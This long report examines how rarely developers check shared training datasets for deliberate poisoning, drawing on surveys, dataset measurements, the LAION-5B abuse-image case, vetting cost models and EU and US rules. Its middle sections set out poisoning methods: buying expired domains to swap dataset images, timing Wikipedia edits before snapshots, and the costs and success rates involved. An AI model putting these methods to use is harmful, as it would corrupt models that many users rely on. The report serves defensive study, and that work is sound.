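We can know that developers are exposed to poisoned data without knowing whether they look for it. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025, since revised), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues studied people who build pre-trained models into other software. They analysed 16 interviews, survey responses from 86 practitioners, and 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI systems.

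The interviews lasted about an hour and covered the stages of a project from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. Three of the 16 participants described examining a dataset's content, by looking at part of the data or at the publisher's description. In pre-training data, they looked for sensitive or inappropriate material, which might show how the model would behave. In fine-tuning data, they looked for signs of careless collection and other risks. One participant would visit the dataset's page and "randomly select some content to manually go through the data".

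Such a selection, like the samples the FineWeb team read, will seldom include a rare poisoned example. Some participants mentioned detecting backdoored data as a concern, but the inspections they described were meant to find content that was unsuitable for other reasons.

Half of the participants said they relied on companies to prevent failures, often because they trusted the reputation of a model's or dataset's supplier. One said that many people chose Meta and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Still, 14 of the 16 tested their models for failures. They mostly worried about offensive answers, false statements and leaks of private information, so they tested for those.

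Gao and colleagues then surveyed a larger group. They recruited 130 people through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and removed 44 who lacked experience, described implausible projects or failed attention checks. Among the remaining 86 participants, 97% rated risks in fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, and 96% said the same of pre-training data. These were among the highest ratings for any concern. But the researchers had based the questions on interviews in which "risks" mostly meant bias, inappropriate content and personal information, so the ratings don't show that 97% of developers worry about poisoning.

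The survey also has no figure for how often developers inspect datasets. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers included frequency questions only for practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. They left out inspection because only three of the 16 had mentioned it, and that count is the best figure in the study. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval for the share of developers who inspect their data would run from 4% to 46%.

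Survey respondents reported ensuring the quality of datasets more often than any other practice. It scored 3.25 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (treated as a critical task), and more than 80% did it regularly or as a priority. But in the interviews, this meant adding more varied examples, filtering out violent or biased material, and masking customers' personal details, not searching for tampering. One participant, for instance, collected recordings of rural accents so that a speech recognition system would work for more children.

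### Why early checks fall short

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers know about possible failures but often do too little about them while preparing a project and choosing a model. Only five interviewees described studying information about the model, three examined datasets, and three considered which users or information might be especially sensitive. Most other precautions came later, when developers were testing and adjusting the model. The researchers argue that developers who assess risks at the start will have fewer problems later. This is especially true of poisoning, because after training the developer has to find a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is.

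Their second complaint is that developers had no common method for evaluating models. Some tried a few random questions, while others combined automated measures with human reviewers. In the survey, 79% agreed that it was hard to work out what risk policies required of them. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff were the biggest difficulties, each averaging 4.26 out of 5. Poor documentation particularly hinders vetting, because developers can't examine a model's pre-training data without knowing what it was.

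However, the interviewers asked about "AI safety", which participants mostly took to mean problems such as invented facts, privacy leaks and offensive output. A developer who also scanned data for tampering might have thought of that as security and not mentioned it. So the study probably reflects which failures developers think of first, but it may understate what they do about them.

The incident records can't settle the matter. The researchers linked 66 of the 874 incidents (7.6%) to the content of fine-tuning data and four (0.5%) to pre-training data, and these categories include accidental problems as well as any tampering. About half of all incidents involved unreliable models. But the database relies on public reports, and the public sees what a product does but not its training data. A failure caused by poisoned data would probably enter the database as a reliability problem.

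### Whether anyone has measured vetting

None of these figures measures what share of developers check shared data for deliberate tampering. Boenisch and colleagues asked whether respondents had taken measures to prevent poisoning. Those measures can include restricting access to data or using training methods that tolerate bad examples, so a "yes" would not show that anyone had examined the data.

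In the survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers had a mean of 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers would look much the same, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis. They also left out a question about how easily respondents could judge the quality of their training data. They acknowledge that they do not know what quality checks public data receives, or how those checks would affect an attack.

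The claim that developers rarely vet shared data therefore rests on indirect measures. At least 24% of one sample had never heard of poisoning, many people in another thought their data was out of attackers' reach, and only a few in a third mentioned looking at datasets. These results make widespread vetting unlikely, but they don't show how often developers vet data, and the largest survey dates from 2023.

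A direct survey would have to ask about something specific, such as whether anyone examined the last outside dataset the respondent used for training for deliberate tampering, how they did it, and what they found. It would need a "don't know" option, since the person who trains a model may never meet the person who prepared the data. A general question like "Do you check your training data?" would be much less useful, because anyone who removes duplicates could truthfully say yes. Polls by companies that sell security products can have the same problem, and those companies also have a commercial interest in alarming results. Without the exact questions and details of how the company found its respondents, such a poll would be weak evidence about vetting.

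## What measurements of shared datasets reveal about checking

Researchers have looked for signs that people check shared data in the public records of how it is published, downloaded and discussed. In one case, these records also show how long harmful material stayed in a popular dataset before anyone reported it.

### Pictures that change after a dataset lists them

Many image datasets contain only web addresses, usually with a caption for each, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later, and may get different pictures from those the dataset's maker saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this difference. They measured how much of ten well-known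 datasets an outsider could have replaced by buying expired web domains.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports on ten image datasets whose domains were all looked up from two data centres in May and August 2022. A domain counted as expired only if all four lookups failed. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were on expired domains, and the three oldest datasets had the largest shares. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

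Such small shares can be enough to manipulate a model. The researchers trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, but kept the original captions. In 60% of attempts, the model classified a chosen picture as the object they wanted. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, flag a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

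New datasets were vulnerable too. The Korean company Kakao Brain released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, so they measured it the same day. An attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Collecting the image links had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed before the release.

An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison only later downloads, so the danger depends on how many people still download the dataset. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for the missing pictures. They returned only an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers, so they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at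 least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests to them. For one dataset, this reduced 2,401 IP addresses to 64. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the method misses people who spread a download over several addresses or use only part of a dataset.

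Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that such an attack had already happened. In CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed within a year of its release, and 4.2 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. That makes a large, crude attack less likely, but it leaves most of the changed pictures unexamined. Because almost half the pictures in LAION-400M had changed, a developer would not be alarmed to find that one of them had.

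### Whether anyone compares hashes

A hash check would stop split-view poisoning, but when Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of their images. Both are small collections of celebrities' faces, and neither has an official download program, so people use scripts that others have written. For each dataset, the researchers tested the six most popular scripts, and only one of the six compared the hashes. The FaceScrub script did this automatically, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

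This is the closest the evidence so far comes to measuring checking directly. The curators had already supplied the hashes, and comparing them takes almost no computation, yet most developers of download tools left that step out. Some users may have compared the hashes themselves or examined the images in other ways after downloading them. But a developer who relied on a popular script would usually have had no protection against tampering.

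The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weakness. Six datasets then gained SHA-256 hashes of their images (SHA-256 is a standard method of computing hashes):

| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | Share on expired domains | Image hashes before the warning | Image hashes after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | Yes | Yes |
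| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | Yes | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | No | No change reported |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | No | Yes |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | No | Yes |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | No | Yes |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | No | No change reported |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | No | Yes |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | No | Yes |
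| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | No | Yes |

The last column follows the main text of the paper's revised version. A table in that version still lists the six datasets as lacking hashes, presumably because it shows the situation before the warning. COYO-700M does have perceptual hashes, which stay the same when somebody resizes a picture or saves it in another format, but an attacker can design a different picture with the same hash.

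Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. Developers have a good reason not to use it. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website shrinking its images. A developer who required matching hashes would therefore have thrown away 62% of the pictures still available.

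Three more large datasets of web images (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still came out without hashes in 2023, after the warning in the first version of the paper.

### Wikipedia copies made at predictable times

The second weakness is the predictable timing of Wikipedia's periodic copies, which preserve even edits that volunteers soon undo. In an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, someone makes an edit just before a copy is taken. They studied 18 months of past edits, measured how long volunteers took to undo bad ones, and estimated how precisely an outsider could predict when Wikipedia's software would copy each article. They did not edit any articles themselves.

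The predictions were usually right to within about half an hour, and about a third of reversals took more than an hour. The researchers estimated from these figures that a malicious edit could have reached the copy for 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other languages they tested, 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2%. Nobody could realistically alter all the exposed articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts.

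Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying any corrections trusted editors make in that time. They estimate that waiting a day would allow 90% of bad edits to be removed, compared with 50% after five minutes. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the researchers do not report that the foundation changed its procedure. Either remedy would also depend on an editor recognising the edit as bad, and a plausible false statement could survive for much longer than a day.

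### What developers discuss in public

If many developers vetted shared datasets, some would presumably ask for advice, compare tools or report their findings. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched for security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models, data and code. They started with more than 2.2 million discussions from projects that appeared on both sites. A keyword search found few relevant ones, so they trained a small language model to recognise the rest, which gave them 312,868 discussions from 4,636 projects. They then analysed 753 of these by hand, after excluding 116 others that were unrelated to security.

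The researchers defined security broadly enough to include accidents, and the most common problem was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. Data integrity problems, which include poor quality, contamination and tampering, came up 29 times in 28 of the 753 posts (3.72%). The researchers give no separate count for poisoning, so at most 28 posts raised it, and probably fewer. One img2dataset user complained that a downloaded dataset contained "multiple malicious urls and sites with phishing attacks". In another project, someone worried that the owners of borrowed computers might tamper with data while processing it.

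The 3.72% figure is not a good estimate for all 312,868 discussions. Nearly half of the hand-read posts came from Hugging Face, which supplied less than 3% of the full collection, and the researchers did not correct for this when they combined the two sites.

Solutions for data were even rarer. Nguyen and colleagues found six, all about keeping information confidential, for instance by removing names from medical texts. None would help anyone find poisoned examples. The developers proposed fixes for insecure software packages and other dependencies 192 times, including checksums and signatures to prove that nobody had altered an installation script. They evidently knew how to check that software was genuine, but they rarely discussed doing the same for training data. The researchers point out that security guides recommend vetting data and models before use, but that this is difficult because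 developers often can't see what is inside them.

The shortage of posts doesn't show that poisoning is rare, since people mostly post on a discussion page when something breaks. The posts also come only from open-source projects. A company with a security team would discuss a suspicious dataset internally, and might have good reasons not to disclose it.

### Tracing one dataset to another

A developer who learns that a dataset contains poison needs to know which other datasets contain data copied from it. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to map these connections for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Only 308 listed their datasets directly. For the others, the researchers used a language model to search the descriptions of the underlying models for dataset names, and checked the results by hand. They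 identified 2,406 datasets this way, but could establish only 68 links between them.

Models were much easier to trace than datasets. Of the models that the applications used directly, 42.8% descended from another model, and one family had a chain of 40 successive versions. The longest chain of datasets had two members. Datasets may be copied less often than models, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing documentation, and later studies support this explanation.

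*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines datasets for a kind of training in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct, and traces them to five main sources. This took repeated, laborious detective work because some publishers had reused earlier material without saying so. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes information about datasets' origins as scattered across papers, Hugging Face pages and blogs, and rarely in a standard form. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) proposes a team of automated agents that read these documents and reconstruct a dataset's ancestry. The agents can't recover a source that a publisher never mentioned, since they rely on what the documents say.

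Missing links also weaken the common defence of avoiding suspicious datasets, because a developer may still train on part of one under another name. This can easily happen. In their download records, Carlini and colleagues saw that people seldom fetched the largest LAION collections in full, but used smaller datasets made up almost entirely of pictures from them.

Ma and colleagues also looked for reports of faulty datasets and confirmed only 18. Ten were about data that wouldn't load properly, and eight were about quality, such as wrong labels or irrelevant text. None was about poisoning, but the researchers searched for dataset problems only on Hugging Face and did not include poisoning in their search terms. 72.8% of the datasets had no more than ten downloads, so hardly anyone was in a position to notice a problem in them. Developers can consult public catalogues of known vulnerabilities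 in ordinary software, but Ma and colleagues found no equivalent for datasets, so a user who finds poison has no obvious place to report it.

### What publishers write down

Publishers usually describe a dataset on its card, a page for details such as its contents, collection methods and intended uses. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compares datasets on four public sites against a list of items that good documentation should include. Very few datasets had more than half of the items. Hugging Face had the highest average and the UCI repository, an older academic collection, had the lowest, although the differences were small.

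In the dataset cards studied in *AdaQE-CG* (2026), publishers described a dataset's structure and how it was collected fairly well, but wrote much less about privacy, security and limitations. Someone reading such a card would learn what each column contains but not who could have altered the data.

A fuller dataset card would make vetting easier, since a developer could look up the sources and concentrate on the least trustworthy ones. But it would not prove that anyone had vetted the data, and an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can also write an excellent card for it. FineWeb's documentation is unusually thorough, yet it does not mention tampering.

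Model publishers have similar habits. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models. The main reason was lack of time, which about 64% said often or always got in the way. Only 13% said the same of the need to keep dataset details secret.

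Users, by contrast, wanted to reproduce results and confirm a model's claimed performance. They often expected to find information somewhere other than where publishers put it, and the two groups gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belonged. When users couldn't find what they needed, they searched other sites, ran their own tests or switched to another model. Asked which single change would help most, users favoured a compulsory template for model cards and a requirement to disclose parent models and training data.

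When Ajibode and colleagues asked for the three biggest risks of reusing a model, only 12% of publishers and 9.5% of users chose the provenance of datasets. Contaminated or otherwise faulty training data was chosen by 32% of publishers and 20% of users, but that category covers test questions that have leaked into the training set as well as, potentially, poisoning. Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users looked further back than the model's immediate parent. Most publishers used tags and descriptions on the website to verify that parent, while 24% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspected the model itself. These figures are rough because only about 5% to 7% of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

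*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports similar gaps across far more models. A program generated machine-readable lists of components from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, and the lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Model cards were among the weakest parts. The developers may have kept better records privately, but anyone who downloads a model has only what they published.

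### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Harmful material can stay in a widely used dataset for a long time, as it did in LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures with captions, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION had collected these links from the public web by accident. This was not poisoning, since nobody is known to have added them to influence a model.

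Birhane and other researchers had warned in 2021 that the smaller LAION-400M contained pornography, images of rape and racist material, as Carlini and colleagues note. LAION also had its own filters, which it called rigorous (LAION, 2023). But the discovery came from outside LAION. David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Fortune (2023) that he began looking in September 2023, after someone else in the field noticed suspicious keywords and tipped him off. He thought the dataset's builders were enthusiasts with little experience of the safety measures such a project needs.

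His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), appeared on 20 December 2023, more than a year after many developers began using the data. He compared hashes of the pictures with hashes of known abuse images, searched for pictures similar to the matches, and used automatic classifiers. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023).

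That is about one suspected case for every 1.8 million links. A developer who looked at 10,000 random pictures would have had roughly one chance in 180 of seeing any of them. Published hashes would not have helped either, because the images were already illegal when LAION listed them. Thiel succeeded because child protection organisations keep lists of known abuse images, but nobody has such a list of poisoned examples.

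Some companies may have found these images earlier and deleted them from their own copies without telling anyone. The case shows that the public warning came late, but it can't show how many developers examined the data privately. Likewise, an empty dataset card or a missing hash shows outsiders only what the publisher released, not what anyone checked privately.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its links with lists from child protection groups in Britain and Canada and from the Stanford team. The Decoder reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. About 5.5 billion pairs of pictures and captions remained. The correction did not change the copies that people had already downloaded or the smaller datasets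 they had built from them. To clean those, each owner had to know about the problem and use the new release to find and delete the same links.

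## The costs of vetting and the legal duties to do it

Missing hashes and thin dataset cards may be signs of carelessness, but a developer may also have decided that looking for tampering isn't worth the money. Whether that decision is reasonable depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the cost of vetting a dataset, *p* the probability that somebody has tampered with it, *d* the probability that vetting would find the tampering, and *L* the loss the developer would bear after releasing a model trained on the poisoned data. Vetting prevents the loss only if the data is poisoned and the developer finds the poison, so it pays when

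*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose *p* is 0.1%, *d* is 20% and *L* is $5 million. Vetting is then worth up to $1,000, which buys ten hours of work at $100 an hour. Even a perfect check, with *d* at 100%, would be worth only $5,000. These figures and the other dollar amounts in the examples below are illustrative.

Besides the search itself, vetting includes the cost of reviewing false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million clean records, someone has to check 10,000 of them. At 30 seconds each, that takes 83 hours and costs $8,300, over eight times the budget. Discarding the flagged records unread avoids this cost but loses good data.

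Very large datasets are expensive to examine even by machine. If a language model could read text for 10 cents per million tokens, reading the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would cost $1.5 million. With *p* and *d* as before, that would be worth the cost only to a developer who stood to lose more than $7.5 billion.

### When neglect is reasonable

By this reasoning, many small developers are right not to vet their data. A developer who stands to lose $10,000 from a faulty model should spend no more than $2 on vetting. The interviewees who said they had no time or budget for security may have been making roughly this calculation.

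The argument is much weaker for large companies. If a poisoned model would cost its developer $1 billion, vetting is worth up to $200,000 at the same values of *p* and *d*. A company that trains several models on one dataset can also spread the cost over all of them.

But a large budget doesn't justify every check, because the first hours of work may find most of what can be found. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance of poisoning that would cause a $10 million loss, and that $1,000 of checking finds 20% of poisoning while $5,000 finds 40%. The first $1,000 prevents an expected loss of $2,000, but the next $4,000 prevents only another $2,000, so the developer should stop at the cheaper check.

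### Costs that fall on other people

The developer's loss does not include harm to users. If a poisoned model would cost its developer $5 million and its users another $50 million, vetting is worth $11,000 to everyone together but still only $1,000 to the developer. If vetting costs $5,000, it is in the developer's interest to skip it, even though this leaves users worse off.

Developers may not bear even their own share of the loss. If people trace only one failure in ten back to the developer, the expected loss falls from $5 million to $500,000, and the amount worth spending falls to $100. Subtle poisoning makes failures harder to trace, since a user who gets a bad answer will usually take it for an ordinary mistake.

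Shared datasets create a further problem because an audit that could protect every user may cost more than it is worth to any one of them. If 100 companies use a dataset and vetting is worth $1,000 to each, a $20,000 audit would be worth $100,000 to the group, but no company would pay for it alone.

Even a check that costs less than $1,000 may never happen, because each company can hope that another will pay for it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a check costs $500, any one check protects everybody, and each of *N* users independently decides to vet with probability *x*. Users are indifferent between vetting and waiting when

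500 = 1,000 × (1 − *x*)^(*N* − 1)

where the last factor is the probability that none of the others vets. With two users, each vets with probability 50%, so the chance that neither does is 25%. With 100 users, each vets with probability 0.7%, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 50%. In this model, a popular dataset is less likely to have been vetted than one with only two users.

The model assumes that users can't see what others have done, so a published audit would remove much of the problem. A company with far more at stake than the rest might also vet the data anyway. But the model also assumes that whoever finds poison tells everyone else, whereas the people Mbodji and colleagues interviewed often abandoned a faulty dataset without telling anyone.

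### Estimating a risk that nobody sees

The argument for not vetting data is weakest in its estimate of *p*, because a developer can estimate wages and possible losses but has no good way to count poisoned datasets that nobody has noticed.

A developer who vets regularly doesn't need to know *p* and *d* separately, because their product is the share of datasets in which vetting finds tampering, and the developer can count those. Developers who never vet have no such count, so they lack the evidence that might have justified vetting.

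Even regular vetting provides this evidence slowly. If a company vets 300 datasets and finds nothing, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* × *d* is below about 1%. With a possible loss of $5 million, vetting could still be worth up to $50,000 per dataset. The company would need about 15,000 clean results in a row to show that vetting isn't worth $1,000 per dataset. To estimate how common poisoning is, it would also need to know what share of poisoning its checks find. After 300 clean results, *p* could be as high as 5% if the checks find a fifth of all poisoning, and could have almost any value if they find a hundredth.

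The true value of *p* may still be low, since an attack needs a motive as well as an opportunity. But the NSA and its partners consider poisoning of web datasets a viable threat even from attackers with few resources, because expired domains are cheap. Such an attack could cost less than the $1,000 that vetting is worth in the first example.

### What EU law requires

A law can give companies a further financial reason to vet data by fining those that don't. If a regulator has a 1% chance of discovering that a company did no vetting and would fine it $500,000, vetting saves the company another $5,000 in expected fines, whether or not the data is poisoned.

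The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15(5), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the technical safeguards of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate training data. The same duty covers tampering with pre-trained components, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model for a high-risk use can't ignore that model's history.

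But Article 15 doesn't specify a test for poisoning, a minimum detection rate or an amount of data to examine. The safeguards must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves room for a cost calculation like the one above. A company could argue that access controls and a reputable supplier were appropriate. The article requires companies to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but targeted poisoning can leave that figure almost unchanged. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which might eventually include tests for poisoning.

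Article 10 deals with the data used to build high-risk systems. It requires companies, among other things, to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Checking for bias might reveal poison that makes a system reject applicants from one ethnic group, but it would probably miss a backdoor that lets a particular intruder past a face recognition system, because such a backdoor needn't disadvantage any group.

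These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

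Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether retraining an old system on a new dataset would count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. Companies are supposed to use these standards to work out how to comply, so the standards could still set a specific test for poisoning, as could the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that the Commission has to write. Until then, a company preparing for 2027 knows that it may need measures against poisoning but not which measures would be enough.

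Article 15 also sets requirements for high-risk systems, not datasets, so someone who only publishes a dataset has no duty under it to check the contents, even though a single check by the publisher could serve every later user. The duty falls on companies further down the supply chain, which often know less about where the data came from.

### Voluntary guidance

American agencies have given more detailed advice, but nobody has to follow it. In May 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced data security guidance it had written with the NSA and others. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages military contractors, federal agencies, owners of national security systems and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

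The NSA guidance advises developers to check, "as much as possible", that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before they use it. It suggests looking for statistically unusual records, but sets no threshold for calling a dataset clean. For data from web crawls, it proposes relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appeared on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with many sites. This rule would also discard much genuine material that appears only once.

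The agencies say that organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there is a better way to establish trust. In terms of the formula, a developer who skips vetting because it costs too much has left out the option of training on other data. But few developers of general language models could follow this advice, because they depend on text from the web.

The agencies also want buyers to consider demanding formal certificates from suppliers of datasets and models. This could help with the free-rider problem, since a supplier could vet the data once and pass the cost on to all its customers. However, the supplier would certify only that the data contained no *known* compromised material, so a supplier who had never looked could truthfully sign. Buyers would learn more if suppliers described their filtering methods and provided test results showing how well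 those methods work, as the agencies also suggest.

NIST states that following its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is voluntary. Following it doesn't give a company a legal defence either. NIST recommends comparing hashes and filtering data, but warns that poison may be very hard to find in a large collection. The report doesn't prescribe a test. NIST notes that researchers lack reliable benchmarks for defences against poisoning, and that papers often make different assumptions, so their results can't be compared. A regulator who wanted to require a particular test would have the same difficulty comparing the options.

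NIST also declines to set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends heavily on what the system is for. Each developer therefore has to estimate *p*, *d* and *L* for itself.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets government policy and doesn't by itself oblige private developers to examine their training data, although ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that it "mandates" secure and resilient AI in national security and other safety-critical uses.

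### What large developers disclose

Large developers could show that they vet their data by describing the process in the documents they publish with new models. However, NIST observed in March 2025 that few developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, publish key details even about their data sources. Companies may have disclosed more about screening since then.

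Developers have reasons not to disclose details of their training data and methods. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a data licence may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and saying more may expose a company to more legal claims. A company that announced it had screened for poisoning could face awkward questions if someone later found poisoned data. Describing the screening in detail could also help an attacker avoid it.

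For these reasons, if a document doesn't mention tampering, readers can infer little about whether the company did anything about it. Statements about removing duplicates, personal details, violent material or badly written pages don't settle the matter either. To show that it vets data, a company would have to say that it looked for deliberate manipulation and in which data, and ideally report how much planted poison its methods found in a trial.

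### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

Some precautions are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if poisoning is very rare. If comparing hashes costs $10 in computing and staff time and the possible loss is $5 million, the comparison is worthwhile once *p* × *d* exceeds 0.0002%. Having to discard harmless data that no longer matches usually costs more than the comparison itself.

A hash can also show that somebody processed a dataset as described. Steps such as removing duplicates can be made to give the same output every time, so an outsider with the same raw data and program can repeat them and compare hashes of the output. If the hashes match, nobody tampered with the data during that step.

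The same method doesn't work for a trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that small variations in the order of calculations accumulate during training, so two runs on the same data produce different models even without tampering. If an outsider repeats the training and gets a different hash, that doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. They suggest using hashes for every repeatable step and concentrating other safeguards on the training run itself.

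A digital signature helps show who released a file. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact version. The NSA guidance recommends that curators sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. Signatures make it harder for an outsider to pass off an altered copy as the official one, but a publisher can unknowingly sign poisoned data.

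Signatures also fail if an attacker gets into the system that produces them. In early 2026, attackers compromised the process for building and publishing LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models, and released a version that stole passwords and keys. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a hijacked process can add malicious code and still issue valid signatures. Signed records of each step in a process, made with tools such as in-toto and SLSA, have the same weakness, because they shift the user's trust from the file to whoever signed the record.

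Provenance records help mainly after somebody has found a problem. The NSA guidance recommends a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, with a new entry for each lasting change, even cropping a picture. If a developer learns that one website supplied poison, the log shows which records came from there. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, in which investigators trace a model's suspicious behaviour back to the training examples responsible. In the formula, good records mostly reduce *L*, because the developer can repair the damage sooner, and do less to raise *d*.

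Developers have to make these records when they collect the data. An outside supplier may change how it cleans its data without announcing a new version, and a developer who didn't record what arrived and when can't reconstruct that history later. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS store fixed versions of a dataset, so a developer can return to exactly the data used for an earlier model, including any poisoned examples.

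Content credentials attach signed information to pictures and other media files about who made them and how they have changed. They can expose a false claim about a photograph's origin, but can't show that the photograph or its caption is truthful.

A bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that went into a product. When somebody discovers that a dataset is poisoned, companies with complete lists can quickly see whether they used it. A list can't reveal poison that nobody has found, or a source that a supplier left out. Cesarano and Monperrus note that these lists and dataset cards describe components one at a time, without connecting them across organisations. After Thiel found illegal images in LAION-5B, he recommended withdrawing models trained on it where possible, but no software could find all of those models.

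Somebody also has to maintain these records and act on them, alongside everything else a developer depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system. The projects relied on 11,508 further packages, which contained nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. A fault in some of this software could also alter the training data, since a change to the rules for collecting data can change what ends up in a dataset even if nobody touches the original sources.

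## Tampering that was found, and how it came to light

Developers could better estimate *p*, the probability that somebody has tampered with a dataset, if they knew how often tampering had happened before, but nobody seems to know. The security company Vectra AI says in *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for this in any survey or analyst's report it checked. Only a small number of cases are known, and in most of them it is unclear whether a trained model changed at all.

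### Malware samples and a chatbot

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files to be scanned by security companies' programs. The companies can also use the uploads to improve their detectors, so uploading misleading files in bulk could affect many products at once.

According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many similar samples had arrived within a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that all of them had the same compile time, the time stamp recorded when a program is built. Someone had apparently run one sample through a tool that rewrites code and uploaded the resulting variants. Nobody has publicly identified who did it.

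Several security companies classified the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run, according to an early case record on the code-hosting site Hack Liberty. The record treats this as poisoning of the models that identify malware. But a detector that had never trained on the variants might have classified them the same way, because they looked so much like the original. To show that the uploads changed a model, someone would have to compare its classifications before and after training on them, and the record cites no such test.

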